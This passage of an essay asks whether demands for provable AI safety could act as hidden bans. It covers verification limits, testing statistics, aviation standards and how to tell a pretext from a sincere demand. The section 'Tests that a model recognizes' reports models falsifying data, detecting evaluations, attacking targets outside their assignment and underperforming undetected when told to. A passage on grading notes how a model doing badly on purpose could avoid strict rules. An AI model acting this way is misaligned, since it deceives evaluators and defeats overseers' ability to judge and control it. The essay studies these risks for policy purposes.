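No universal method exists, so they wrote a series of "deciders", each of which could handle a large family of programs. Most of these deciders look for a set of situations that includes every situation the program reaches, contains none in which it stops, and from which no step leads out. If such a set exists, the program runs forever. The set can also include many situations the program never reaches, so nobody has to predict the program's exact behavior. Thirteen programs were beyond all the deciders and needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a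 repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so running it would not have revealed the loop.

Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that checking an AI for harm requires simulating it. The busy beaver proofs use another method, which engineers can also apply to a water plant. To prove that chlorine never exceeds the limit, they look for a set of plant conditions that includes the current one, excludes every overdose, and stays closed, meaning that no permitted command can take the plant outside it.

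But the busy beaver work also shows a limit to CSER's reply, because some particular programs are beyond ordinary proof as well. People have built a 25-state program that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. (The conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.) Deciding whether this program stops would settle the conjecture. A 748-state program stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics lead to a contradiction, and if they don't, those axioms cannot prove that it runs forever.

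CSER says that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle. That is true of programs that people write, but Blanchard and colleagues found six-state programs that they believe are mathematically very hard by searching through all the possibilities. Neural networks also come from a search, in which training adjusts billions of numbers until the results look good, so a developer can't assume that they will be easy to reason about.

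A regulator doesn't need a perfect checker, either. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no checker can be at once sound (it never approves an unsafe system), complete (it approves every safe one) and tractable (it finishes in a reasonable time). The paper also proves that moving from idealized machines to real ones with limited memory doesn't remove the problem. Checking then becomes possible in principle but is far too slow in the worst cases.

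Completeness is the obvious property for a safety standard to give up. The regulator would then approve no unsafe systems, but would reject some safe ones because nobody had proved them safe. Developers of those systems could fairly object. But the standard would amount to a ban only if the checker rejected every system worth building, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it would.

### Machines built to halt

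In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that Rice's theorem rules out a method for checking arbitrary AI systems. They propose that developers instead build systems from parts and operations they have already proved to have the desired property. This restriction still leaves infinitely many systems to choose from.

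An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps for each input. If its input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and in principle somebody could try them all and judge every output. This is impossible in practice, because even a page of 2,000 characters at 8 bits each allows 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ inputs, a number with more than 4,800 digits.

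So Melo and colleagues suggest a filter. A "judge" program checks each input and output to decide whether the output is acceptable. If it isn't, the system sends a harmless substitute that the judge is sure to accept. Every output the system sends therefore passes the judge, whatever the network does inside. For the water agent, the judge could be one line of code that checks whether the dose lies between two limits, and the substitute could be a standard dose. Like the pump that requires a proof with every command, the judge checks the dose rather than the agent.

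The guarantee can fail when the model runs in a loop. An AI agent feeds its outputs back in as new inputs, calls other software and decides when it has finished. The whole system may run forever even if each piece halts, so a judge that waits for a final output may never see one. CSER's suggestion that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs also fits current AI agents poorly, since much of a coding agent's purpose is to write and run new programs. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. This works even for an agent that writes its own code, as long as the agent can't tamper with the counter.

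They also propose giving the AI a goal that includes a penalty for time, which eventually outweighs any reward for continuing. This is much weaker than a counter because it stops the system only if the system really pursues the goal its designers gave it, and whether an AI does that is the question Melo and colleagues set out to answer.

They acknowledge that a system that halts may still be dangerous, and that halting only makes it possible in principle to check the system's safety. They also say that the main practical difficulty with the filter is defining the judge.

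### Writing down "no harm"

A judge that checks a chlorine dose can be written in one line, but one that checks for harm to humanity would need a definition of harm. Goertzel's objection that "safety" is too vague to prove remains strong.

Yampolskiy collected more than thirty descriptions of what AI safety researchers are trying to achieve. One is that the AI "won't want to do bad things". Another, by a researcher named Worley, is fully mathematical. Let U_H(x) measure how much humans value an outcome x, and let U_A(x) measure how much the AI values it. The AI is aligned if, for all outcomes x and y,

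U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

In words, whenever humans like y at least as much as x, so does the AI. An AI that values every outcome equally always meets this condition, because its U_A(x) always equals U_A(y). So although the condition looks reasonable and a computer could reason about it, an AI that is completely indifferent to whether everybody lives or dies counts as aligned. A developer could correctly prove that a system met this specification, but the proof would be worthless as evidence of safety.

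Worley gave this formula as a starting point and went on to refine it. The gap is easy to close once somebody notices it, but the worry is about gaps that nobody notices. Somebody also still has to write down U_H, which is the hardest part, and Worley doubts that humanity has consistent preferences to write down.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behavior are fundamental, not just practical. That may be true of a complete specification of everything people care about, but engineers can write narrower specifications that are still useful, such as "This agent never sends data outside the building," and perhaps prove them. That rule prevents one way of doing harm, and a long list of such rules could prevent many. Nobody knows how long the list would have to be for a superintelligence, which might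 find ways of doing harm that the people writing the list had never imagined.

### Proofs about the physical world

Even with a good specification, a proof is only as reliable as its world model.

Goertzel raised this problem in 2010, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. A proof is about mathematical computers, he wrote, but real computers are physical objects, and our understanding of physics changes radically from time to time. The proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". This is a weak objection for a water plant. Pumps kept working after relativity and quantum mechanics overturned physics, because new theories have to agree with the old ones about everything already measured well. The objection is stronger for a superintelligence, which might discover physics that we don't know and use it in ways the proof doesn't cover.

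Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules today, an objection that doesn't depend on any revolution in physics. Even with such rules, he adds, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about a system's starting state. To prove that an AI-designed molecule will harm nobody, for example, we would need a model of the human body, and of each particular body that might take in the molecule. Dickson notes that engineers have understood these limits for decades, and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification in AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

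Defenders of the approach reply that a proof can use a rough model, as long as its errors are on the safe side. For example, engineers who don't know how fast chlorine decays in a pipe can prove a result for every rate between two generous bounds. This works well for pipes but badly for human bodies and societies, where safe bounds would be so wide that almost nothing could be proved from them.

Defenders also concede that the slow spread of formal methods is some evidence of serious difficulty. They argue that the coming decade will be different because people will face much more powerful adversaries and AI will bring much more mathematical skill. That is a fair reason to expect more proofs. Dickson's complaint, however, is about missing knowledge of the physical world, which has to come from measurement rather than mathematical skill.

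In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports using formal verification alongside other safety methods, but thinks that many papers claim far too much for it. Experience in chip design seems to support his view. Engineers prove small parts of a chip correct, such as the circuit that divides numbers, and test the full design by simulation.

### Networks that nobody wrote by hand

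The AI system itself is also hard to reason about. In many neural networks, each unit passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Each unit thus has two modes, and for each combination of modes across the network, the network's calculation is simple arithmetic. But a network with only 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

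Clever methods can skip most of these combinations, but they don't always succeed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 proof that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. It also cites a 2026 result about a simplified form of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The memory needed to check a simple property of these simplified transformers can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

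Like Rice's theorem, these results concern the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to verify. The busy beaver researchers solved a problem that is harder in theory. But their programs had only five states, and the work still took hundreds of contributors and two years. A frontier model has at least billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody chose them with a proof in mind.

One way around the problem is to replace the network with a program that can be proved correct. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's procedure and rewrote it as a Python program. His team then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the network's training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it would be much harder to produce a program that captures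 what a language model knows about chemistry or persuasion.

Still, the talk bears directly on the charge that a demand for proof is a hidden ban. Tegmark says his policy of making AGI illegal unless it has "provable safety bounds" is easier to defend because proof is not impossible. He evidently accepts that the policy would be harder to defend if nobody could comply. He also adds "quantitative safety bounds at least", and a developer can have a quantitative bound without a theorem.

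### What cheap proofs change

For decades, the most practical objection to formal verification was the labor. People had to write out every step of a proof in a form that a computer could check, which could take years even for a modest program. In 2026, AI took over much of that work.

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Two months into checking an earlier version, a reviewer had exposed a gap that took a year to repair. Mathematicians expected to spend years putting the proof into a form that a computer could check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents running on its Claude models did it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the finished proof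 uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The only mathematical guidance humans gave was occasional instructions about what to work on next.

Early teams of agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the agents moved to a shared platform that tracked which statements depended on which others.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who had a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks Claude's formalization tells us nothing about mathematics but everything about what formalization can now do. The agents were given a statement already known to be true. A developer who wants to prove an advanced AI safe must first work out what statement to prove, and doesn't know whether it is true.

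Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree about what it means. Anthropic still ran a separate check to confirm that the statement its agents had proved matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. No library holds an agreed statement of "this system will not harm humanity", so a proof of AI safety could not be checked this way. The computer will accept a valid proof even if the agents have proved the wrong statement about an AI.

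A statement about an AI may also be false. Someone who sets a thousand agents to prove that a chatbot never gives dangerous advice will probably get a counterexample instead, because the chatbot probably does give dangerous advice now and then. The counterexample would be useful, but the developer would still have to build a better chatbot. Cheap proofs help most with software designed from the start to be provable, such as the filter on the chlorine pump, the counter that stops an agent, or the operating system the agent runs on. Cost used to be a good reason not to verify these parts, but it is becoming less so as proofs get cheaper.

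### Where the five standards stand

For a superintelligence, the standards between certainty and reasonable care are all unmet, but none of the theorems makes them impossible.

| Standard | Narrow systems | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Impossible, because any assumption about the world may be false | Impossible, for the same reason |
| Proof under stated assumptions | Met for some train scheduling, chip arithmetic and the core of an operating system | Unmet: nobody has an adequate specification or world model |
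| Ceiling on risk | Within reach where a fixed device limits the damage and failures are easy to count | Unmet: nobody has the evidence to support a number |
| Safety case | Within reach where the system is too weak or too confined to do much harm | Unmet: the available arguments weaken as systems get smarter |
| Reasonable care | Met by careful developers | Developers can try to meet it, but nobody has established what good practice is |

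Even a tic-tac-toe program, which is simple enough to verify completely, runs on a computer that can catch fire. Certainty about safety is therefore impossible for a reason that has little to do with Rice's theorem. A law that required literal certainty would prohibit the tic-tac-toe program too, which suggests that hardly anyone who asks for safe AI is asking for certainty.

Whether advanced AI can be proved safe under stated assumptions is disputed. Goertzel doubted in 2010 that anyone could prove, given reasonable assumptions about physics, that a real AGI would never stray far from its original goal. He thought his own GOLEM design might be provably safe but would need far too much computing power to be practical. Nobody has refuted him by building such a system. But he was estimating difficulty, and his estimate of how hard it is to produce proofs looks much weaker than it did, though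 his doubts about the goal itself look as strong as ever. A legislature that wanted a proof requirement developers could meet would have to list particular properties, such as a hard limit on what an agent can reach or a shutdown that always works, and accept that a system with all of them might still be dangerous.

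## How an unmet condition becomes a halt

Suppose the city passes an ordinance that no AI agent may run the water plant until its developer has shown that it is safe. Ten years later, people still run the plant. The ordinance never mentions a ban but has worked as one. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. The developer must meet the standard before any work goes ahead.
2. Nobody can meet the standard.
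3. The law prohibits the work for as long as the standard is unmet.
4. The authorities accept no other evidence of safety and never revise the standard.

If all four conditions hold, the result is a ban, whatever the council intended, but all four are necessary. If the ordinance covers only the chlorine pump, the agent can still read the sensors, and the developer can learn from its performance. If a developer can meet the standard after three years of work, the city has imposed a three-year delay. If applications go through after 90 days unless the council objects, a missing proof doesn't block one by itself. If the council may accept a mechanical stop on the pump instead of a proof, or may vote for a lower standard, the halt lasts only until the council does so.

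A lasting ban also needs all four conditions to stay true. A standard that nobody can meet this year halts development this year, but not necessarily after that. The condition about revision is never strictly true, because a legislature can amend its own laws. In practice, it depends on whether the people who could change the rule will want to. Goertzel's argument that nobody can prove an AGI safe establishes at most one of the four.

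### What has to wait

Whether an unmet safety condition halts AI development depends largely on which work the rule stops. The forum post *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* proposes delaying AGI until the risk is acceptable, which its author says could come "anywhere between soon and never". One commenter, who had followed such debates since the 1990s, replied that "Relinquish this until it's safe" is a nice slogan but hard to turn into rules, partly because researchers may not be able to make much progress on safety without also getting closer to AGI.

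If that is right, a rule against all work on AGI also stops the research that could end the halt, so the unmet standard becomes impossible to meet. This is probably the easiest way to create a permanent ban by accident. A rule that stops only the training of larger models, or only their release, still leaves researchers with existing models to study.

OpenAI has announced a conditional halt of this narrower kind. According to Transformer, an AI news site, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch of the GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 that the company would not let its ability to monitor its models' alignment degrade "beyond a certain level", and added, "We will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence." Only scaling would stop, so safety research could continue. But as Transformer points out, nobody has said what the level is. Nor did Pachocki define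 "enough confidence", the exit condition that would end the halt. OpenAI can therefore decide that its monitoring hasn't degraded that far, while a regulator who disliked AI could use the same words to decide that confidence never came back.

### Proof or evidence

In April 2023, Akash (2023) argued in *Reframing the burden of proof* that companies should have to prove their models safe, rather than auditors having to prove them dangerous. Akash gave three reasons. First, the possible harm, human extinction or permanent loss of control, is much larger than the benefit of getting safe AI a few years or decades sooner. Second, tests may miss dangerous properties, especially if a model hides them. Third, AI companies have more money, staff and access to the models than any auditor. Akash, like Tegmark and Omohundro, used drug approval as an example.

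A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that anyone who thinks "AI development should be banned" should say so. Akash answered that requiring developers to show safety beyond a reasonable doubt seemed quite different from a ban. The commenter disagreed, arguing that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so the rule would be a full ban if regulators enforced it literally. If they didn't, the commenter expected a requirement that had little to do with safety. Developers might have to submit a 6,000-page "proof" that only large companies could afford to write, or prove something narrow, such as that a model will never output a racial slur.

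Another commenter had suggested "burden of evidence" as a better phrase, and expected that in practice a company would report spending a certain amount on looking for problems and finding none, which any large AI company could already do. So readers of one short post took its central demand to mean anything from a total ban to a modest testing budget.

Akash clearly meant evidence, and said elsewhere in the discussion that regulators should be flexible about what kind they accept. But the commenter had a point, because Akash concedes in a footnote that nobody had concrete answers yet about what evidence would be enough, and says we should err on the side of caution until companies have developed tests that can provide it. A regulator who followed that advice in 2023 would have had to refuse every powerful new model. That would have been a halt, though it could have ended as soon as somebody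 worked out what evidence to require.

### How much testing a number requires

A numerical limit makes the requirement clear, but it may not avoid this problem, because testing cannot always confirm that the limit has been met.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It then gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p need enough trials that a system failing at rate p would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

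(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to n = 3/p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. That is why the self-driving car needed three million miles for a limit of one in a million. A limit of one in a billion takes about 3 billion trials. At 10,000 trials a day, 3 million trials take 300 days and 3 billion take about 820 years, so a legislator could make a demanding rule impossible to meet by changing the limit from one in a million to one in a billion.

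Those figures are for a system that never fails. If it fails once, testers need about 4.7 million trials rather than 3 million to support the one-in-a-million claim. If the developer fixes the fault, the system is a different one, so strictly speaking the count goes back to zero.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA worked through this problem for software that lives depend on, such as aircraft controls. Their example was a requirement that the chance of failure over ten hours be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers can run several copies at once, but Butler and Finelli thought they could rarely afford more than ten, which would still take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure. With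 10,000 copies, it would take about 114 years. A proper test would take longer, because one failure is far too few for good statistics.

They also examined two shortcuts, one of which is to fix bugs as they appear and project the improvement forward. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

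The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. AI models trained on much of the same data also seem unlikely to fail independently.

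Butler and Finelli called the result "a terrible bind", because we must either lower the requirement to something that testing can measure or give up on measuring it by experiment. Bev Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

Testing takes far less time for a system that receives inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. For a system that takes one input a day, with a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli's expected wait falls to 1.32 years. A water agent that set the chlorine dose once a day might be such a system. An AI company can also run many more trials at once than an aircraft maker can. At 10 million simulated trials a day, 3 billion take 300 days. So the number of trials required doesn't by itself turn a strict limit on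 an AI system's failures into a ban. It is harder to establish that the simulated trials are enough like real use.

### How aviation got past the number

Airliners fly with software that nobody has tested for a million years. Regulators managed this by accepting a different kind of evidence.

The main aviation software standard, DO-178C, offers no guidance on predicting a program's reliability from data about its development. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Instead, developers have to show how they wrote and checked the software, and the worse a failure would be, the more they have to do. For the most critical programs, they trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, test the code against the requirements, and show that the tests exercised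 every decision in it. People who didn't write the code check much of the work.

None of this evidence yields a figure of one in a billion, but regulators accept it as a good reason to trust the software, and decades of flights give them grounds to think they are right. In terms of the four conditions, nobody could meet the numerical standard by testing, but the authorities accepted other evidence, so no ban followed.

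AI developers can't simply copy this. A frontier model has no line of code for "do not deceive the operator" that a reviewer could trace back to a requirement, and superintelligence has no operating record. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, warn that formal verification will only be practical if engineers design the system for it. Engineers could check a filter on the chlorine pump using aviation's methods, but nobody has an equally simple filter for an AI that advises millions of people.

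### Tests that a model recognizes

The 3/p rule assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. AI models, unlike flight software, now often detect that they are being tested.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in six settings designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while an earlier OpenAI model had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when the model reasoned for longest. Partly because of this awareness, and partly because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

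OpenAI got more useful results from a more realistic test. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI models and had Astra redo the final step of each in a simulated workspace. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these. A monitoring program flagged 34 of its responses for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for the earlier model. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model had expressed suspicion of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is decent evidence that the improvement was not entirely due to Astra behaving better when it suspected a test, although a model may notice a test without writing it down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models reports that such awareness is significant in Mythos 5 and "not always verbalized".

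The monitor gave none of Astra's responses its highest rating, which is for misbehavior that is part of a wider plan. Even if all 54,218 tasks had been fair trials and the monitor had missed nothing, the 3/p rule would support only the claim that such behavior occurs in fewer than about one task in 18,000. A widely used model could handle 18,000 tasks in minutes.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises to see whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade internet access. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes they are, the exercise overstates the danger. But the institute notes that in earlier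 incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they attacked real systems.

The problem seems to be worse in newer models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He thinks it is safe to assume that later versions will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. That prediction goes well beyond these findings. Still, more computers won't solve this problem as they might solve the 820-year one, because 3 billion trials that a model recognizes as tests only show how it behaves in tests.

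OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test when told to, without its monitors detecting it. A model that did this unprompted could make itself look too weak to be dangerous. For now, developers can't meet a strict standard for the most capable models by testing their behavior alone. That may change, and other kinds of evidence might meet the standard.

### Why a temporary halt might not end

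In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a pause on AI could easily outlast its purpose. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years and had no fixed end date. This could happen, for example, if governments announced a temporary pause and kept extending it.

Barnett thought governments would extend it by default if companies had to "prove", in a strict sense, that their systems were safe. He saw no way to do this, mainly because an AI might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. Without an incredible breakthrough in understanding what goes on inside models, he did not expect anyone to meet the standard in six months. He doubted that anyone would meet it in decades, "or perhaps even centuries". The results on test recognition make his worry about hidden intentions look better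 founded than it did in 2023. His time estimates are guesses, for which he offered no calculation.

He also explained why lawmakers might not relax the standard. During a pause on training, chips keep getting better and cheaper. When the pause ends, companies can use all that computing power at once, and AI could become much more capable very quickly. Lawmakers who foresee this jump will hesitate to end the pause, and the jump gets bigger the longer they wait. Other people may also come to depend on the halt, such as workers who expect AI to take their jobs. These pressures could prolong the halt even if nobody planned a permanent ban.

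But Barnett himself thought a long halt would be very hard to maintain, because training keeps getting cheaper and any country that defied it could become extremely rich. One reader replied that development would move to the most permissive countries until other governments felt they had to lift their own pauses to keep up. So a rule may work as a ban on paper, or in one country, while AI development continues worldwide. Barnett stressed that he found an endless pause only "somewhat plausible", not very likely.

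Another reader, who supported a moratorium, objected that nobody had to wait for a verdict on AI as a whole. If experts concluded that some form of AI was safe in some situations, regulators could permit that form and keep restricting the rest. This is a good answer to the fear of an all-or-nothing halt, though the same reader wanted permanent restrictions on any system that wasn't "pretty rigorously provably safe". Barnett opposed a general halt that could end only with a strict proof, but he was sympathetic to requiring licenses for powerful AI systems and liability insurance for AI companies.

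### Breaking the chain

Lawmakers who want a strict requirement but not a hidden ban can prevent the ban in four obvious ways, each of which makes one of the four conditions false.

| What the ban depends on | Change that removes it | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must meet the standard before any work goes ahead | Graded requirements | A test report to read sensors, a safety case to set the chlorine dose, a proof to override the operators |
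| Nobody can meet the standard | An attainable threshold | A failure rate that testers can confirm in a stated number of trials |
| The law prohibits the work for as long as the standard is unmet | An expiry date | The prohibition ends after two years unless the council votes to renew it |
| The authorities accept no other evidence and never revise the standard | Equivalent evidence, judged independently | An outside engineer may accept a mechanical stop on the pump in place of a proof |

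Logically, one of these is enough to prevent a lasting ban. The objection is that each also lets someone weaken the standard until it protects nobody.

Graded requirements give developers a reason to keep their systems just below the threshold for strict rules, or to split one powerful system into several that each qualify as modest. The regulator also has to determine each system's grade, usually by testing what it can do, and a model that does badly on purpose without anyone noticing may be graded too low. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by grading systems on what they are connected to, since poor test results wouldn't conceal that a model controls a chlorine pump.

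An attainable threshold may be too lax. Suppose regulators set the limit at one in 100,000, one of the example ceilings that Wasil and colleagues give. Testers could confirm it at 95% confidence with 300,000 failure-free trials, which would take 30 days at 10,000 trials a day. But if airlines flew 10 million hours a year with software that caused one crash in every 100,000 hours, they would have 100 crashes a year. Passengers wouldn't accept that failure rate, even though testers could easily measure it. For loss of control over AI, it's also unclear whether one trial is a single answer, a day's work or the whole period for which a company uses a model.

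An expiry date is the bluntest of the four. If a halt ends on schedule and nobody has learned anything, the danger is the same as before, and Barnett's jump in capability may make it worse. Developers who know the date can also wait it out rather than spend money on safety research. The date doesn't reliably prevent an indefinite ban either, because the council can keep renewing the halt. A milder version would require the council to vote by a set date on whether to keep, change or end the prohibition, which would stay in force until the vote. This would make somebody take responsibility for extending the halt, but the ban would continue if the council never voted.

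Accepting equivalent evidence worked for aviation and seems the most promising change for AI, but it depends heavily on who judges the evidence. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* includes an argument for keeping the burden of proof firmly on the companies, because evidence about advanced AI will be sparse and companies can hide bad results or avoid looking for them. If the companies carry the burden, thin evidence seems like a reason to pause rather than go ahead. The reply is that companies should carry the burden, but that an emphasis on safety cases can be expected by default to just lead developers to make bad ones.

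An independent judge could reject bad safety cases, but only if it had access to the model and the developer's unfavorable results, and didn't depend on the developer for its next contract. Such a judge could still cause a long halt by turning down every application. Written reasons for each refusal would help, because a developer can't address a reviewer's general unease without a specific objection to work on.

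## How to tell a pretext from a sincere demand

Suppose a city council member says she will vote against the water plant's AI agent until its developer proves it is safe. Her demand for proof is a pretext, because her real worry is that the agent will replace the plant's operators, one of whom is her brother. She talks about poisoned water because voters care more about that than about her brother's job.

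Suppose a council member demands proof that a development won't harm the water, but her real worry is her brother's job. She would drop the demand if the city promised him a job for life, even without proof. If the developer gave her proof, she would find something else to object to. A sincere council member would keep the demand after the job offer and drop it after seeing proof. Many people are somewhere in between, because a person can worry about both the water and a brother. It seems fair to call a demand a pretext only when the speaker would make it even without the stated worry.

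Calling a demand for perfect safety a pretext is a claim about someone's motives, so it is hard to prove. Critics of AI safety demands often make this claim on evidence that better fits another explanation.

### What people mistake for a pretext

A council member who says that no machine should ever run the town's water is openly asking for a ban. He may be wrong, but his demand is not a pretext. His allies on the council may want something milder, and his speech is not evidence that they secretly want a ban too.

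Another member sincerely wants a proof that nobody can supply. The agent never runs, but we can't infer her motive from that, because an honest demand can halt work as thoroughly as a dishonest one. If she knows that nobody can comply and says so, she is openly asking for a ban. If she instead lets voters think the developer only has to try harder, she is misleading them about what her rule will do. Critics can fairly object to that, but it isn't a pretext, because her fear of poisoned water is real.

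Other people support a rule because they profit from it. In 1976, the economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government office that reviewed proposed regulations, and found that some companies were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. He explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they think Sunday drinking is wrong, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like them because their legal competitors have to close. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* adds that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get such a law passed without the Baptists. Yandle also mentions the London weavers of the thirteenth century, who got a provision into Magna Carta that required all cloth in the realm to match London's dimensions.

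In this story, only a bootlegger who preaches against drink is using a pretext. He wants people to keep drinking and to buy from him. The Baptists are sincere, and a bootlegger who keeps quiet offers no pretext.

People often confuse two accusations about AI safety rules. One is regulatory capture, where a company bends regulation to its own advantage. The other is that a rule is a hidden ban. A company that sells AI gains little from a standard it can't meet itself, so capture should produce a rule that large companies can meet and small ones can't, whereas a hidden ban needs a rule that nobody can meet. However, a company that has fallen behind might welcome a temporary halt for everyone. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, called his own theory "crude", and it does sort people too neatly, but it helps distinguish the two accusations.

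People can also apply a strict standard selectively without noticing. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) illustrates this with an imaginary "Science Czar" who judges research on the minimum wage. When economists find that it helps, with a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in 20, he asks for one in 100. When they meet that standard, he asks for a randomized trial. The world's governments run one for ten years, and he asks whether other trials went unpublished because their results were dull. Then someone reports a statistically insignificant hint of harm from six restaurants in Ohio, and he declares the question settled. Each of his earlier objections was reasonable, but his readiness to accept such weak evidence of harm shows that he applied his standard selectively.

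The Czar probably knows what he is doing, but Alexander's medical example seems closer to how most people behave. Someone excited about a new cancer cure finds possible faults in twenty studies that saw no effect, sincerely believes these criticisms, and doesn't ask whether the one favorable study has the same faults. A council member could likewise demand proof that the agent will never overdose the chlorine without having asked how often the human operators do. She might change her mind if someone pointed this out.

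### What to look for

The most direct approach is to ask whether the person would accept a system that met the standard. It is easy to say yes, so it is better to name a specific piece of evidence and ask for a written commitment to accept it before anyone has produced it. Some people will honestly answer that they would still refuse, which means they want a ban.

If people who demand safety say what would satisfy them, and a developer could meet that condition, that is good evidence that they are sincere. Someone using the demand as a pretext has a reason to stay vague, because a developer might meet a precise condition. But people are also sometimes vague because they don't know what to ask for. Akash admitted in 2023 that nobody had concrete answers about what evidence of safety would be enough, which looks like ignorance rather than a pretext.

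Another sign of sincerity is that the person works on meeting the standard. Somebody who spends years trying to make a safety proof possible probably wants one. But the absence of such work doesn't show that the demand is a pretext, since most patients who want drug trials have never run one.

Comparing how someone treats AI with how they treat other risks is harder than it seems, because the risks have to be similar. A person who wants proof that superintelligence is safe but rides in elevators without such proof isn't being inconsistent, since no elevator can kill everybody. An engineered virus might come close to doing so, and someone who would let a laboratory release one on modest evidence but insists on a theorem for AI would need to explain the difference. Alexander mentions a statistician who is unhappy with the rigor of nearly everything, and doesn't object to him. A person like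 that may be impractical, but he isn't looking for an excuse to halt AI development.

The most suspicious behavior is raising the standard whenever a developer is about to meet it, though even this can be innocent if new evidence prompted the change. For example, once evaluators found that models often recognize when they are being tested, a regulator who used to accept good test results had a sound reason to ask for more.

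### The institute that wanted to build it

The Singularity Institute's early publications show that it wanted to build AI, which is some evidence that its demand for provable safety was not an excuse to stop it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) sets out a near-book-length design for an AI that would benefit people. The institute had launched its own project to build such a system and wanted it to arrive before other powerful technologies, such as nanotechnology.

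In a chapter on policy, Yudkowsky marks three approaches with a plus or a minus. Regulation gets a minus because he expected a committee to enforce whatever rules sounded most plausible to it. He also didn't believe that anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would guarantee a Friendly AI if developers obeyed it. "Relinquishment", in which humanity gives up the technology altogether, also gets a minus. He argued that computers would keep improving, which would put AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then smaller groups, and eventually "a lone hacker in a basement". "Selective support", which means picking the technology you like and trying to speed it up, gets a plus.

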